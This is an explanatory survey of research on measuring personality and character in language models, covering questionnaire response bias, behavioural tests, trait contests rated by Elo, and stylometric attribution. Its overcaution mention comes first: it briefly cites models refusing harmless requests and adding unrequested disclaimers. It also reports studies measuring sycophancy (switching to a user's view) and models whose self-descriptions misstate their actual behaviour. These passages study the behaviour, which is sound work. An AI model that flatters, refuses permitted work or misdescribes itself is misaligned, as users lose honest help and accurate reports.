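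That gap of 0.71 points is about as large as the standard deviation of people's openness scores, which is 0.66 in the human data behind the table above. A tester can't tell from the scores whether ChatGPT-4o behaves less openly in Chinese or whether the translated statements are harder to agree with, and would have to compare its behaviour in the two languages to find out.

Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that changing the format of the answer options, or even reversing their order, gave the same model different scores. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can make answers steadier. In *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on about 2,100 personal essays whose writers had been labelled high or low on each Big Five trait. They then gave the models the IPIP-NEO in three formats, with numbers,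 words or letters as the answer options. After fine-tuning, the spread of answers fell by about 15–33%.

The steadier answers rarely matched the intended personalities. Five traits that can each be high or low make 32 possible profiles, and Rajput and colleagues counted how many of the 32 each model reproduced in full. The best result was three, from a version of Gemma that had not been fine-tuned on the essays, and no fine-tuned model got more than two. Random guessing would get at least three right about 8% of the time.

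A full match is a harsh standard, since a model that got each trait right 80% of the time would match all five only a third of the time. But the gain in steadiness is also open to doubt, because Rajput and colleagues calculated the spread over the 32 target profiles. Some of the reduction could mean that the fine-tuned models had become worse at telling the profiles apart.

### Separating a trait from a habit of answering

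In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) gave models a 50-item Big Five questionnaire and found that some often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. This is a *response bias*, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of the question.

In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) measured how much of the difference between models comes from such biases. They gave the IPIP-NEO to 56 models, asking each item in a fresh conversation at temperature zero, and compared the answers with those of 20,993 people. Forty-six of the models were open, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini.

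They treat each answer as the result of a trait, a bias and noise:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is the answer, m is the midpoint of the scale (3 on a 1–5 scale), and θ is the trait level. The key k is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias b is positive for a respondent who tends to choose high numbers and negative for one who tends to choose low numbers, and ε is random noise. A higher θ raises answers to forward-keyed items and lowers answers to reverse-keyed ones, whereas b shifts both in the same direction.

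The noise roughly cancels when a tester averages many items. The average forward answer, F, is then θ + b, and the average reverse answer before recoding, R, is 2m − θ + b. Solving these two equations gives an estimate of each quantity:

- trait: θ = m + (F − R)/2
- bias: b = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model's average answer is 4.2 on the forward-keyed neuroticism items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. It has agreed, on average, both that it worries and that it stays calm. Its estimated trait level is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and its bias toward agreeing is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. The model would look anxious or calm depending on which items a tester used. The forward items alone would give a neuroticism score of 4.2, while the reverse items alone would give 6 − 3.4 = 2.6 after recoding.

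Across a group of respondents, the correlation between forward and reverse averages shows whether they differ mainly in the trait or in bias. It is negative if they differ mainly in the trait, because those with high forward averages have low reverse averages, and positive if they differ mainly in bias, because both averages rise and fall together. Across the five traits, the correlation ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 in people and from +0.61 to +0.81 in models.

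Meyer and colleagues convert the correlation ρ into the share of variance due to bias with the formula (1 + ρ)/2. For neuroticism, the correlation is +0.68 in models, which gives 84%, and −0.82 in people, which gives 9%. Across all five traits, bias accounts for 81–90% of the variance between models and 9–16% of the variance between people.

Five models gave the same number to every item, which is the most biased way to respond. Without them, the correlations fell only to between +0.55 and +0.74, so bias would still account for more than three-quarters of the variation.

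These percentages describe differences between models, not the make-up of any one model's score. If developers had trained all 56 models to have much the same character, their traits would vary little, and even a modest bias would account for most of the differences in their scores. The result is therefore compatible with models having real but similar traits, though it gives good reason not to rank them using forward items alone.

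### How bias can look like reliability

Meyer and colleagues also explain why earlier researchers could get high reliability figures. If half of a group of models lean towards high numbers and half towards low ones, the first half will score higher on every item of a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items. The items will correlate strongly, and Cronbach's alpha will be high, even if the content of the statements doesn't affect the answers. If half of the items are reverse-keyed, recoding flips the order of the models on those items, and the positive and negative correlations cancel out.

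They tested this on 29 measures: the five Big Five scales and 24 tests of risk-taking. The correlation between the proportion of reverse-keyed items in a test and the average correlation between its items was −0.95 in models, compared with −0.41 in people. For models, they could therefore predict how reliable a test would look almost entirely from its proportion of reversed items.

On tests with few or no reverse-keyed items, alpha for the models was between 0.85 and 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as good evidence of a single trait. On balanced tests, the average correlation between items was about zero. The pattern held across ten combinations of prompting methods, including showing the earlier questions, reversing the order of the options and reading the answer probabilities directly. Models' trouble with negation doesn't explain the pattern, because removing the reverse-keyed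 statements that contain a negation barely changed the Big Five results.

The biases were also stable within a model, particularly within one questionnaire. This is another possible explanation for the reproducible, model-specific profiles that reviewers consider the field's most robust finding. A model that always leans towards 4 will get the same profile every time it takes the same test, and that profile will differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from that of a model that leans towards 2.

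Meyer and colleagues don't know where the biases come from. Some models in the panel leaned towards agreement and others towards disagreement, which flattery of the user doesn't explain, since it should make models agree more. Social desirability doesn't explain the biases either, because it counts as part of the trait in their equation. A model that answers so as to look calm gives opposite answers to opposite items, so an estimate corrected for response bias can still contain a good deal of social desirability.

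### How far balanced tests and better models help

An obvious remedy is to use equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items. If a proportion p of the items are reverse-keyed, the equation gives an ordinary recoded score of θ + (1 − 2p)b, so the bias disappears when p is one half. The IPIP-NEO comes close, with 27 of its 60 neuroticism items reverse-keyed, which leaves only a tenth of the bias in the score. The model in the example, with a trait level of 3.4 and a bias of 0.8, would score 3.48.

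The headline figure of 81–90% therefore overstates the problem with the full IPIP-NEO. If bias accounts for 84% of the systematic variation in raw neuroticism answers, removing nine-tenths of each model's bias cuts its share of the variation in the final scores to about 5%. The objection is much stronger for one-sided tests, which include many of the risk questionnaires in the same study. Balancing can't create differences between models, though, and once the bias has cancelled, the remaining trait differences may be too small to distinguish from noise.

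Balancing also assumes that a model's bias is equally strong on forward and reverse items. Good reversed statements are hard to write, and Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the answer scale on half of the items instead. Nobody has tested that yet. Meyer and colleagues did test reversing the scale on every item, and it doesn't help.

More capable models seem to be less biased, though the evidence is uneven. Among the open models, size correlated only weakly with bias (−0.14 to −0.25), and the correlation was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased. Their typical bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about double it on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to support much analysis, and the correlation between their forward and reverse averages was still positive.

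The proprietary models' advantage fits with earlier findings that larger models are more reliable (Serapio-García and colleagues) and vary less between runs (Tosato and colleagues). Because of this advantage, results from a panel with many small models may be a poor guide to the chatbots that most people use. A tester can check any one model, since estimating its bias requires only its average answers to the two kinds of item.

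### Whether the questionnaire or the model is at fault

Even an unbiased test can only measure differences that exist. In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) looked for personality differences among 244 models from 49 families. They first assessed five Big Five questionnaires on *content validity*, which is whether the items are relevant to what is being measured and cover it properly. The original human items were inadequate, but versions adapted for language models could be adequate, so they used the best of the five for the main test.

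Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. A ranking of models by agreeableness or openness would therefore reflect very little of that variance, even if repeating the test produced the same ranking.

The scores also had the wrong structure. In people, the five traits are largely separate, so how agreeable someone is is not a good guide to how organised they are. Researchers check this with *factor analysis*, which identifies groups of items that rise and fall together. Zierahn and colleagues found that four of the five traits had merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92. Sühr and colleagues had also failed to recover the human five-factor structure in their earlier tests.

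A model's agreeableness score thus carries almost the same information as its scores on other traits, possibly because post-training pushes them all in the same direction. Zierahn and colleagues found that models shifted towards socially desirable traits after they were tuned to follow instructions. If this training affects some models more than others, those models will score better on several traits at once. Similarly, Tosato and colleagues found that larger models scored higher on all four desirable traits and lower on neuroticism.

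Zierahn and colleagues conclude that Big Five scores don't measure anything equivalent to human personality in language models. The same team had reached a similar conclusion on conceptual grounds in *LLMs Aren't Human* (2026), which checked test responses against six defining characteristics of personality and found none fully met. But a model could have a stable character that doesn't divide into the same traits as human personality. Users care whether a chatbot adds needless warnings or refuses harmless requests, and Big Five questionnaires don't cover either behavior.

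Many questionnaire items written for humans are also hard for a chatbot to answer sensibly. "I like to go to parties", for example, only makes sense for someone with a body and a social life. Meyer and colleagues accept that such items may be invalid for models but warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. On this view, the problem lies in the questionnaire, and better items should reveal a character that the old ones missed.

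Adapting the items for models has had mixed results. Tosato and colleagues rewrote their questionnaires, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example. The answers varied about as much as they did with the original wording, so human-centred wording can't be the main cause of the instability they found. They describe the new versions as preliminary. A rewritten item may also no longer measure quite the same trait, since focusing on negative aspects is as much a habit of reasoning as a sign of low mood.

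Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote a new questionnaire instead of using a human one. He wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave them 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. The answers formed five reliable, replicable factors, with alphas of at least 0.93. This is the best evidence so far that a questionnaire without human categories can find consistent structure in models' self-descriptions.

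Response bias also produces high alphas on a one-sided test, so high alphas alone are not conclusive. Contreras also found that the models' self-reports differed from their behavior. A model may not be able to describe its own habits accurately. For example, it may call itself concise because its training text describes good assistants that way, even if its answers are long.

Some researchers avoid asking models to describe themselves. In TRAIT, for example, a model reads a situation and chooses a response. Meyer and colleagues describe other approaches that collect judgements about more than 100,000 words, or open-ended answers to many paraphrases of the same proposition, and use statistics to separate bias from a model's own pattern of responses.

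Replacing statements with choices doesn't necessarily remove response bias. In the risk-taking tests, a model that always picks option B will look adventurous if B is always the gamble and cautious if B is always the safe choice. Meyer and colleagues found that such tasks were, if anything, more sensitive to bias than self-ratings. On one task, Cronbach's alpha fell to −0.52.

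## Testing traits through behaviour and forced choices

A model's description of itself is mainly useful if it predicts what the model does. Contreras found a gap between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour with a questionnaire written for chatbots. Other researchers have looked for such a gap by giving models a questionnaire written for humans and then a set of tasks.

### Whether self-descriptions predict behaviour

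Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 instruction-tuned models the BFI and a questionnaire about self-control. The same models also did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments:

- In a card game, they chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some cards win points and others lose them. Turning over more cards counted as taking more risk.
- They matched good and bad attributes with two social groups, for example typically Black and typically white names, which gave a score for stereotyping.
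- They answered factual questions and rated their confidence twice. Comparing confidence with accuracy, and the two ratings with each other, gave two measures of honesty.
- They answered moral dilemmas, then saw each one again with a user's opposing opinion in front of it. Switching to the user's side counted as sycophancy.

Research on people suggests which way each trait should relate to each task. For instance, extraverts take more risks, and people with more self-control stereotype less. In the models, only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected by chance. Chance alone would make about 5% of links significant at the usual threshold, so the models' self-descriptions probably had some connection with their behaviour, but the findings on people didn't help to predict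 its direction.

Some large models did better, matching the human direction for 64% of links in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% in GPT-4o and 82% in Qwen3 235B, though only the Qwen figure was clearly above chance. These figures come from repeated runs of each model, in which the questionnaire scores differ only because of the system prompt, the temperature and chance. This is a bit like asking whether one person takes more risks on days when they feel more outgoing. A model with a perfectly stable trait would give the same scores every time, so those scores could not correlate with its behaviour.

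Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, then tried to work out from the scores which runs had included that instruction. A one-standard-deviation rise in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had included it by at least 36, while the same rise in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4. Similarly, an instruction to show self-control changed the questionnaire answers but had no reliable effect on risk-taking. However, an agreeable person needn't give in on a moral dilemma, so a more direct test of agreeableness might have detected a change.

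Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models with each other, which avoids the problem with repeated runs. They gave each model standard questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, and paired each questionnaire with an everyday task. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for 24 men and 24 women of matching ages and occupations, and the researchers counted stereotyped words, such as "warm" for women and "brilliant" for men. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who said they were white or Black. For moral values, the models gave advice on dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld a value such as fairness or respect for authority.

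Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, much as in people, so the questionnaires passed one standard check. But the scores correlated only weakly or negatively with what the models did. For example, models that gave less racist answers tended to show a larger gap between the neighbourhoods they recommended to white and to Black users. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, that gap grew from 0.86 in the smallest model to 3.21 in the largest, on an index that adds up seven measures such as income and unemployment.

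Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger a trained caution that a request for a reference letter doesn't. Knowledge may matter too, since the smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, recommended almost equally good neighbourhoods to both groups (a gap of 0.01), possibly because it knew too little about the neighbourhoods to discriminate. If larger models know more about American cities and about which questionnaire answers are acceptable, the two scores will move in opposite directions.

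The result on sexism is less reliable. Every model scored between 1.42 and 1.75, where 1 means no stereotyping, and some scores varied by more than 0.1 between repeats, so the ranking of models is uncertain. The list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Some of the apparent sexism therefore comes from English grammar, because "her work" in a letter about a woman raises the score while "his work" in a letter about a man does not.

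### A trait as a pattern of behaviour

A weak correlation can therefore come from a poor test of behaviour as well as from a poor questionnaire. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, offer a formal definition of what a behavioural test should measure. A *trait measure* m takes a list of prompts c and the model's responses r, and returns a score s:

m(⟨(c₁, r₁), …, (cₙ, rₙ)⟩) = s

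The score might be the percentage of replies that contain flattery, and a trait is one particular value of it, such as flattering in 20% of replies. A model has that trait consistently if its scores on k repeated samples stay close to s, which means that their mean squared deviation is small:

MSD = (1/k) Σ (sᵢ − s)²

Suppose two models each flatter in 20% of replies on average. Across three batches of prompts, the first flatters in 18%, 20% and 22% of replies, and the second in 0%, 20% and 40%. Their mean squared deviations from 20 are about 2.7 and 267, so only the first shows the trait consistently. A *character* is a set of traits that a model shows consistently.

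The definition always refers to a particular set of prompts. It doesn't involve the model's internal workings, so a tester can use it without deciding whether the model really has beliefs or wishes.

A small standard deviation isn't always evidence of a settled character. If a model shows a behaviour with probability μ in each of n replies, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of √(μ(1 − μ)/n). With 100 replies, that is 5 percentage points for a model that flatters half the time, but only 2.2 for one that flatters 5% of the time. Models near either end of the scale therefore look more consistent for purely arithmetical reasons. Ward and colleagues note this effect in their results, where models with middling scores had the widest spread.

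They also tested for intentions by changing the situation. For example, a user reports a headache and the model suggests a painkiller. The tester then adds that the user has already taken one. A model that intends to help should now choose a different helpful answer, while one that has merely learned to associate headaches with painkillers may repeat itself. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Sonnet, and the largest Llama and Mistral models scored almost perfectly on helpful and harmless intentions. The smallest models did worst, but they are also worse at reasoning about a changed situation, so their low scores may reflect ability rather than character.

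### Scenario tests

A scenario test, such as TRAIT, infers a model's traits from what it chooses to do or recommend in many concrete situations. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, built TRAIT from 8,000 questions covering the Big Five plus Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. They made it in four steps:

1. They took 71 statements from two human questionnaires, such as one about being outgoing and sociable.
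2. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 more specific descriptions, such as preferring sociable hobbies to solitary ones.
3. GPT-4 turned each description into five situations, drawing on a large database of everyday events. In one, a user who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walks less peaceful, and asks what to do.
4. Each situation got four possible answers, two typical of someone high in the trait and two typical of someone low in it. The choices about walking include going alone and inviting a friend to a mindfulness class.

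To score a model, Lee and colleagues measure the probability it assigns to each answer, with the answers in two different orders, and average the results. This reduces the preference for particular options that distorts many multiple-choice tests. Two psychology professionals checked 200 sampled items and could tell answers showing a high level of a trait from those showing a low level 97.5% of the time.

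When they could answer freely, eight models refused an average of 54% of the BFI's questions but only 3% of TRAIT's. The gain in reliability was smaller. Changing the order of the options, which should be irrelevant, altered 62% of answers on the BFI and 34% on TRAIT. Paraphrasing the questions altered about a quarter of the answers on both tests.

TRAIT and the questionnaires can also give conflicting results for the same trait. On TRAIT, five models trained for chat averaged 56 out of 100 on openness, compared with 68 for four models that had only been pre-trained. Han and colleagues found the opposite with the BFI, where instruction-tuned models rated themselves about 1.5 standard deviations more open than their pre-trained versions. The two studies used mostly different models, but the opposite results suggest that "openness" means different things in the two tests.

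The five situations for each description show how much a model's choices depend on context. On agreeableness, the eight models gave the same kind of answer in all five situations for only 12% of descriptions, and split three to two for 52%. Five fair coin tosses would all match 6% of the time and split three to two 63% of the time. Mixed answers could still reflect differences between the situations, since a sensible adviser might recommend compromise in one dispute and firmness in another. On narcissism, all five answers matched for 61% of descriptions, probably because models seldom choose a narcissistic answer in any situation.

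TRAIT's main weakness is that many of its questions ask for advice, and good advice depends on the user as well as the adviser. Someone who walks to clear their mind may well be better off alone, but a model that recommends this gets a lower score for extraversion, even though it may only be responding to what the user wants. Advice questions do at least test something chatbots really do, unlike questions about going to parties.

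Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used TRAIT to find out whether different kinds of trait-related behaviour have a common source. In a model with 8 billion parameters, they looked for internal features (patterns of activity) that distinguished, say, agreeable from disagreeable reactions to the same situation. They then pushed one feature per trait up or down while the model reasoned about TRAIT's questions and chose answers. The table gives the share of its valid choices that were typical of someone high in the trait, with the effect of an ordinary persona prompt for comparison:

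| Trait | Unchanged | Feature up | Feature down | Prompted high | Prompted low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Extraversion | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Agreeableness | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Neuroticism | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

Between 94% and 99% of the replies with altered features were still coherent enough to score. Openness hardly changed, but the other four traits shifted as intended. The persona prompt also worked on several traits, which qualifies the earlier finding that personas change only self-descriptions. TRAIT's questions are based on questionnaire statements, so a persona may affect answers to them more easily than it affects behaviour in a card game.

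Altering the features also affected scores on SocialEval, a separate test of social abilities. Raising agreeableness, for example, helped with managing anger but hurt performance on some tasks that require pursuing one's own aims. Zhang and colleagues point out that such trade-offs resemble findings about people, but some resemblances are easy to find afterwards when there are many abilities to compare and a large literature on human personality.

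The experiment is good evidence that one internal change can affect several kinds of behaviour, at least in this model. It doesn't validate the questionnaires, because the model never had to describe itself. The researchers had also chosen the features partly because changing them visibly altered the model's answers.

### Forced choices between traits

Maiya and colleagues developed a method that needs neither self-ratings nor written scenarios. They wanted to check whether training had given a model the intended character, and they inferred its preferences from the traits it expressed. The procedure is as follows:

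1. Software draws two traits at random from a list of 144 single words, such as "pedantic" and "supportive".
2. The system prompt tells the model to reply in the manner of one of them, without saying which.
3. The model answers a real user's message from a collection called WildChat.
4. A model judge, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the reply and decides which of the two traits the model adopted. That trait wins the contest.
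5. After 25,000 contests, the results become an Elo rating for each trait.

Suppose the user asks why their bread came out flat and the two traits are "poetic" and "structured". If the model replies with a numbered list of causes, the judge will probably pick "structured", which raises that trait's rating and lowers the rating of "poetic".

The researchers repeated the experiment with three different instructions, telling the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the trait that felt most like itself, or a trait at random. The random instruction is a useful control. If the model still chooses a particular trait most of the time when that trait is offered, its choices can't simply reflect how it interprets words such as "like".

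### How Elo ratings work

Elo ratings come from chess, where they estimate players' strength from the results of their games. If traits A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected probability that A wins is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose "structured" has a rating of 1,200 and "poetic" has 1,000. The expected probability that "structured" wins is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. After each contest, the usual update is:

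new R_A = R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. With K = 32, a win would raise the rating of "structured" by about 8 points, and an unexpected loss would lower it by about 24. The rating of "poetic" changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

The ratings are purely relative, because one trait's rating can rise only if another's falls. A high rating for "warm" means that the model tends to choose that word over others on the list, not that the model is warm by any outside standard. Adding ten very attractive traits to the list could lower the rating of "warm" without any change in the model.

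### Checking the method on models with a known character

Researchers can check a new trait test on models whose traits they already know. Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models to have 11 characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. They then had a larger model reply in character and trained the small model to favour those replies. Finally, they had the small model write about itself and talk to itself in character, and trained it on the resulting text.

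The ratings mostly changed as intended. Both the loving character and the one devoted to human flourishing scored lower on traits such as arrogance, but the loving one became gentler and the other more concerned with ethics. The malicious character became more argumentative and less remorseful. The method can therefore detect large changes in character and distinguish between similar characters.

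Before training, the three models' trait rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.44, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. After all three had learned the loving character, the average was 0.87. The increase is less surprising given that they had learned from the same written statements and the same teacher, GLM 4.5 Air. That model also judged the contests, and a judge may recognise a trait most easily when a model expresses it the way the judge would. The researchers acknowledge that using model judges could introduce bias and circularity.

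The researchers also tested whether the characters persisted when the models were not asked to choose between traits. A separate classifier learned to recognise the 11 characters from ordinary replies to 500 prompts. When told to drop any role-play, the trained models stayed in character more reliably than models given only a persona prompt. In another test, the original model gave the first reply and the trained model continued after the user said, "Tell me more." The classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed and mistaken identifications and has a maximum of 1, was 0.86 to 0.95 for models trained on self-written material and 0.66 to 0.84 for models trained without it.

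Training also made the characters more coherent, as judged by GLM 4.5 Air. It chose the trained model's replies over a prompted model's in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the replies was swapped. The figure for Gemma was close to chance, at 57% with a standard error of 6 points.

These tests of ordinary replies come closer to measuring default character than the trait contests do. But a sarcastic model and a loving one are much easier to tell apart than two commercial assistants.

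### Comparing nine commercial and open models

In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) applied the forced-choice method to nine models from different developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They used the same 144 traits and the same judge, and ran 10,256 contests per model.

The models ranked the traits similarly, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.763 across all 36 pairs of models. The correlation was lowest between Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini, at 0.636, and highest between Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, at 0.906. Traits such as "systematic", "methodical" and "analytical" ranked near the top, and every model put "foolish" and "sycophantic" among its bottom 15.

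The models differed most on traits in the middle of the ranking. For traits with average ranks from 51 to 100, the typical standard deviation between models was 22.5 places, compared with 9.2 at the top and 15.7 at the bottom. "Poetic" varied by 36.8 places and "playful" by 31.1. Krishna and colleagues conclude that the middle traits give each model a distinct personality.

Part of this pattern is arithmetical. A trait with an average rank of 5 across nine models can't rank lower than 37th in any of them, whereas a trait with an average rank of 72 can be near the top in some and near the bottom in others. Chance also matters more in the middle, where many traits have similar ratings. Each trait was in only about 142 contests per model, so a rating near the middle has a standard error of roughly 30 points, which could be enough to move a trait past many of its neighbours. Repeating the contests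 with the same model would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 is more convincing. "Poetic" fell from 29th to 124th, too far to be explained by crowding in the middle of the ranking. "Enthusiastic" fell 47 places, while "patient" rose from 79th to 17th and "structured" from 9th to 1st. These changes fit the judgments of Surge AI's evaluators, who found GPT-5 more professional and less flattering than GPT-4o. The correlation between the two OpenAI models' rankings was 0.831, lower than that between GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

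The method also suits comparisons between two versions. If the traits, messages and judge stay the same, many of their biases affect both versions equally and largely cancel out.

Krishna and colleagues also compared traits typical of an assistant, such as "precise", with creative ones, such as "imaginative". All nine models favoured the assistant traits. GPT-5.1's creative traits had an average rating of 757, the lowest in the study. By the Elo formula, a trait with that rating would beat one rated 1,000 only about 20% of the time.

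The ratings for Grok 4 Fast and Ministral, a 14-billion-parameter model from Mistral, clustered more closely around 1,000. The researchers interpret this as a more neutral identity, in which creative and assistant traits appear at similar rates. But a model that often ignored the instruction to adopt a trait would produce the same pattern, because its contests would have nearly random winners.

### What a forced choice measures

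The contests record which of two traits a model expresses when told to choose one, an instruction ordinary users don't give. A model offered "sarcastic" and "mystical" has to pick one, even if its normal replies are neither. The resulting ranking of traits may therefore be a poor guide to the model's default character.

Trait names also carry approval or disapproval. A model may avoid the word "sycophantic" for the same reason it describes itself favourably on a questionnaire, yet still flatter its users. The low rank of "sycophantic" in all nine models is therefore weak evidence that they rarely flatter. A neutral description, such as "praises the user's ideas", might produce a different ranking.

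A trait can win only if it shows in the reply and the judge recognises it. A model answering a question about spreadsheets can easily be structured but will find it hard to be remorseful. If the judge also tends to call any tidy reply "structured", that trait will rise in every model's ranking, and the models will look more alike than they are. A tester could estimate this error by telling a model which trait of a pair to adopt and counting how often the judge names the right one. A second judge would help show whether the rankings depend on having GLM 4.5 Air as the judge.

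To save money, Krishna and colleagues often tested a smaller or cheaper model in place of a developer's best one, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. They cite evidence that models in the same family have similar capabilities and error rates. This doesn't show that the models have similar characters, and a developer could easily train a fast, cheap model to be terser than a larger model from the same family. Each contest also consisted of a single reply, so the ratings can't show whether a model keeps to its preferred traits in a long conversation or when it works as an agent.

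## Counting features of style and separating style from quality

The trait contests need a model judge, and their results depend on what that judge recognises. A short program can measure many features of style without a judge, by counting the words, headings, bullet points or uses of "perhaps" in a reply. Two people who run the same program on the same replies will get the same counts, though they can still disagree about which replies to collect and what the counts mean.

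### From a count to a comparison

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and a tester counts their *hedges*, words such as "perhaps" and "might" that soften a claim. Model A uses 240 hedges in 40,000 words, and model B uses 180 in 20,000 words. B hedges more often, at 9 hedges per 1,000 words compared with A's 6, although A's higher total makes it look more cautious.

Whether a gap of 3 is large depends on how much the replies vary. Suppose the tester works out the rate for each reply and finds the same averages, 6 and 9, with standard deviations of 4 for A and 7 for B. A *standardised difference* divides the gap by a typical standard deviation:

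d = (9 − 6) / √((4² + 7²)/2) ≈ 0.53

The models differ in hedging by about half a standard deviation. This figure has no unit, so the tester can compare it with the gap in another feature, such as sentence length. The raw gap in hedging has a standard error of √((4² + 7²)/100), or about 0.8, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Reply length still affects d. In a 200-word reply, one extra hedge raises the rate by 5 per 1,000 words, so rates in short replies vary a lot by chance. If both models wrote longer replies at the same underlying rates, the standard deviations would shrink and d would grow.

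Type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, depends on length even more directly. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, but it falls as a text gets longer because any writer repeats words like "the" and "of". *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compares reviews of research papers by people and by 12 models. The human reviews averaged 155 words and had a ratio of 0.73, while the models' reviews averaged 194 to 516 words and had ratios of 0.57 to 0.70. Length explains only part of that gap, since Llama 3.3 70B wrote the shortest reviews of any model and still had the lowest ratio. Comparing only the first 150 words of each review would be fairer.

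*Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that models used "one of the most" 2,787 times, while the phrase occurred 870 times in a large collection of human writing. The models' count is about 3.2 times as high, but the two counts can be compared directly only if both collections contain about the same number of words.

### Grammar and favourite words

Software can also label parts of speech and grammatical constructions. Reinhart and colleagues (2025) used such software to compare six models with human writers. They gave the models 500-word passages written by people, had them continue each passage for another 500 words, and then measured 66 features of grammar, vocabulary and rhetoric. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises their method and results.

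Models trained to follow instructions used present participial clauses, as in "Checking the dough, she sighed", two to five times as often as people did. They also used nominalisations, such as "fermentation" for "ferment", 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used words like "camaraderie" and "palpable" more than 100 times as often. This last difference is the largest but may matter least to a reader. If people use "palpable" once in a million words, a model that uses it 100 times as often still uses it only once in 10,000.

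*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with models contained 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked to make minimal edits to an existing essay, models cut pronouns by 31–56%, while human editors typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. The paper interprets the missing pronouns as a loss of first-person argument. This is plausible, but repeating nouns instead of using "it" or "they" would also reduce the number of pronouns. Counting "I" and "my" would test the interpretation more directly.

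These comparisons use human writing as the standard, but human writing also varies. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore compares the gap between model and human text with the normal differences between two consecutive passages of human text. A gap no larger than those differences is weak evidence of a distinctive model style. Model text that varies much less than human writing also counts as a failure to imitate it.

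### Recognising a model from its text

Instead of choosing features, a tester can train a classifier to identify which model wrote a reply. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trained one on 10,000 replies each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and tested it on another 1,000 from each. The classifier identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

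To find out what gave the models away, the researchers removed or altered parts of the text and trained a new classifier on the result each time:

| Text given to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original replies | 97.1% |
| Words without punctuation or formatting | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| The same letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
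| Paraphrases by another model | 91.4% |
| Translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice is clearly very informative, since the classifier's accuracy hardly depended on word order. Even a simple statistical model of single words and word pairs reached 85.5% accuracy, and a person can inspect how it works. It associated GPT-4o with "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and Claude with "according to" and "based on".

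The classifiers for paraphrases and translations were trained on the rewritten text. Their results show that clues to the source survive rewriting, but not that a classifier trained on ordinary replies would recognise a paraphrase. Sun and colleagues conclude that the language models also differ in what they say. That is probably right, but a paraphrase or translation also tends to keep the original's rough length and order of points, which could help to identify the source.

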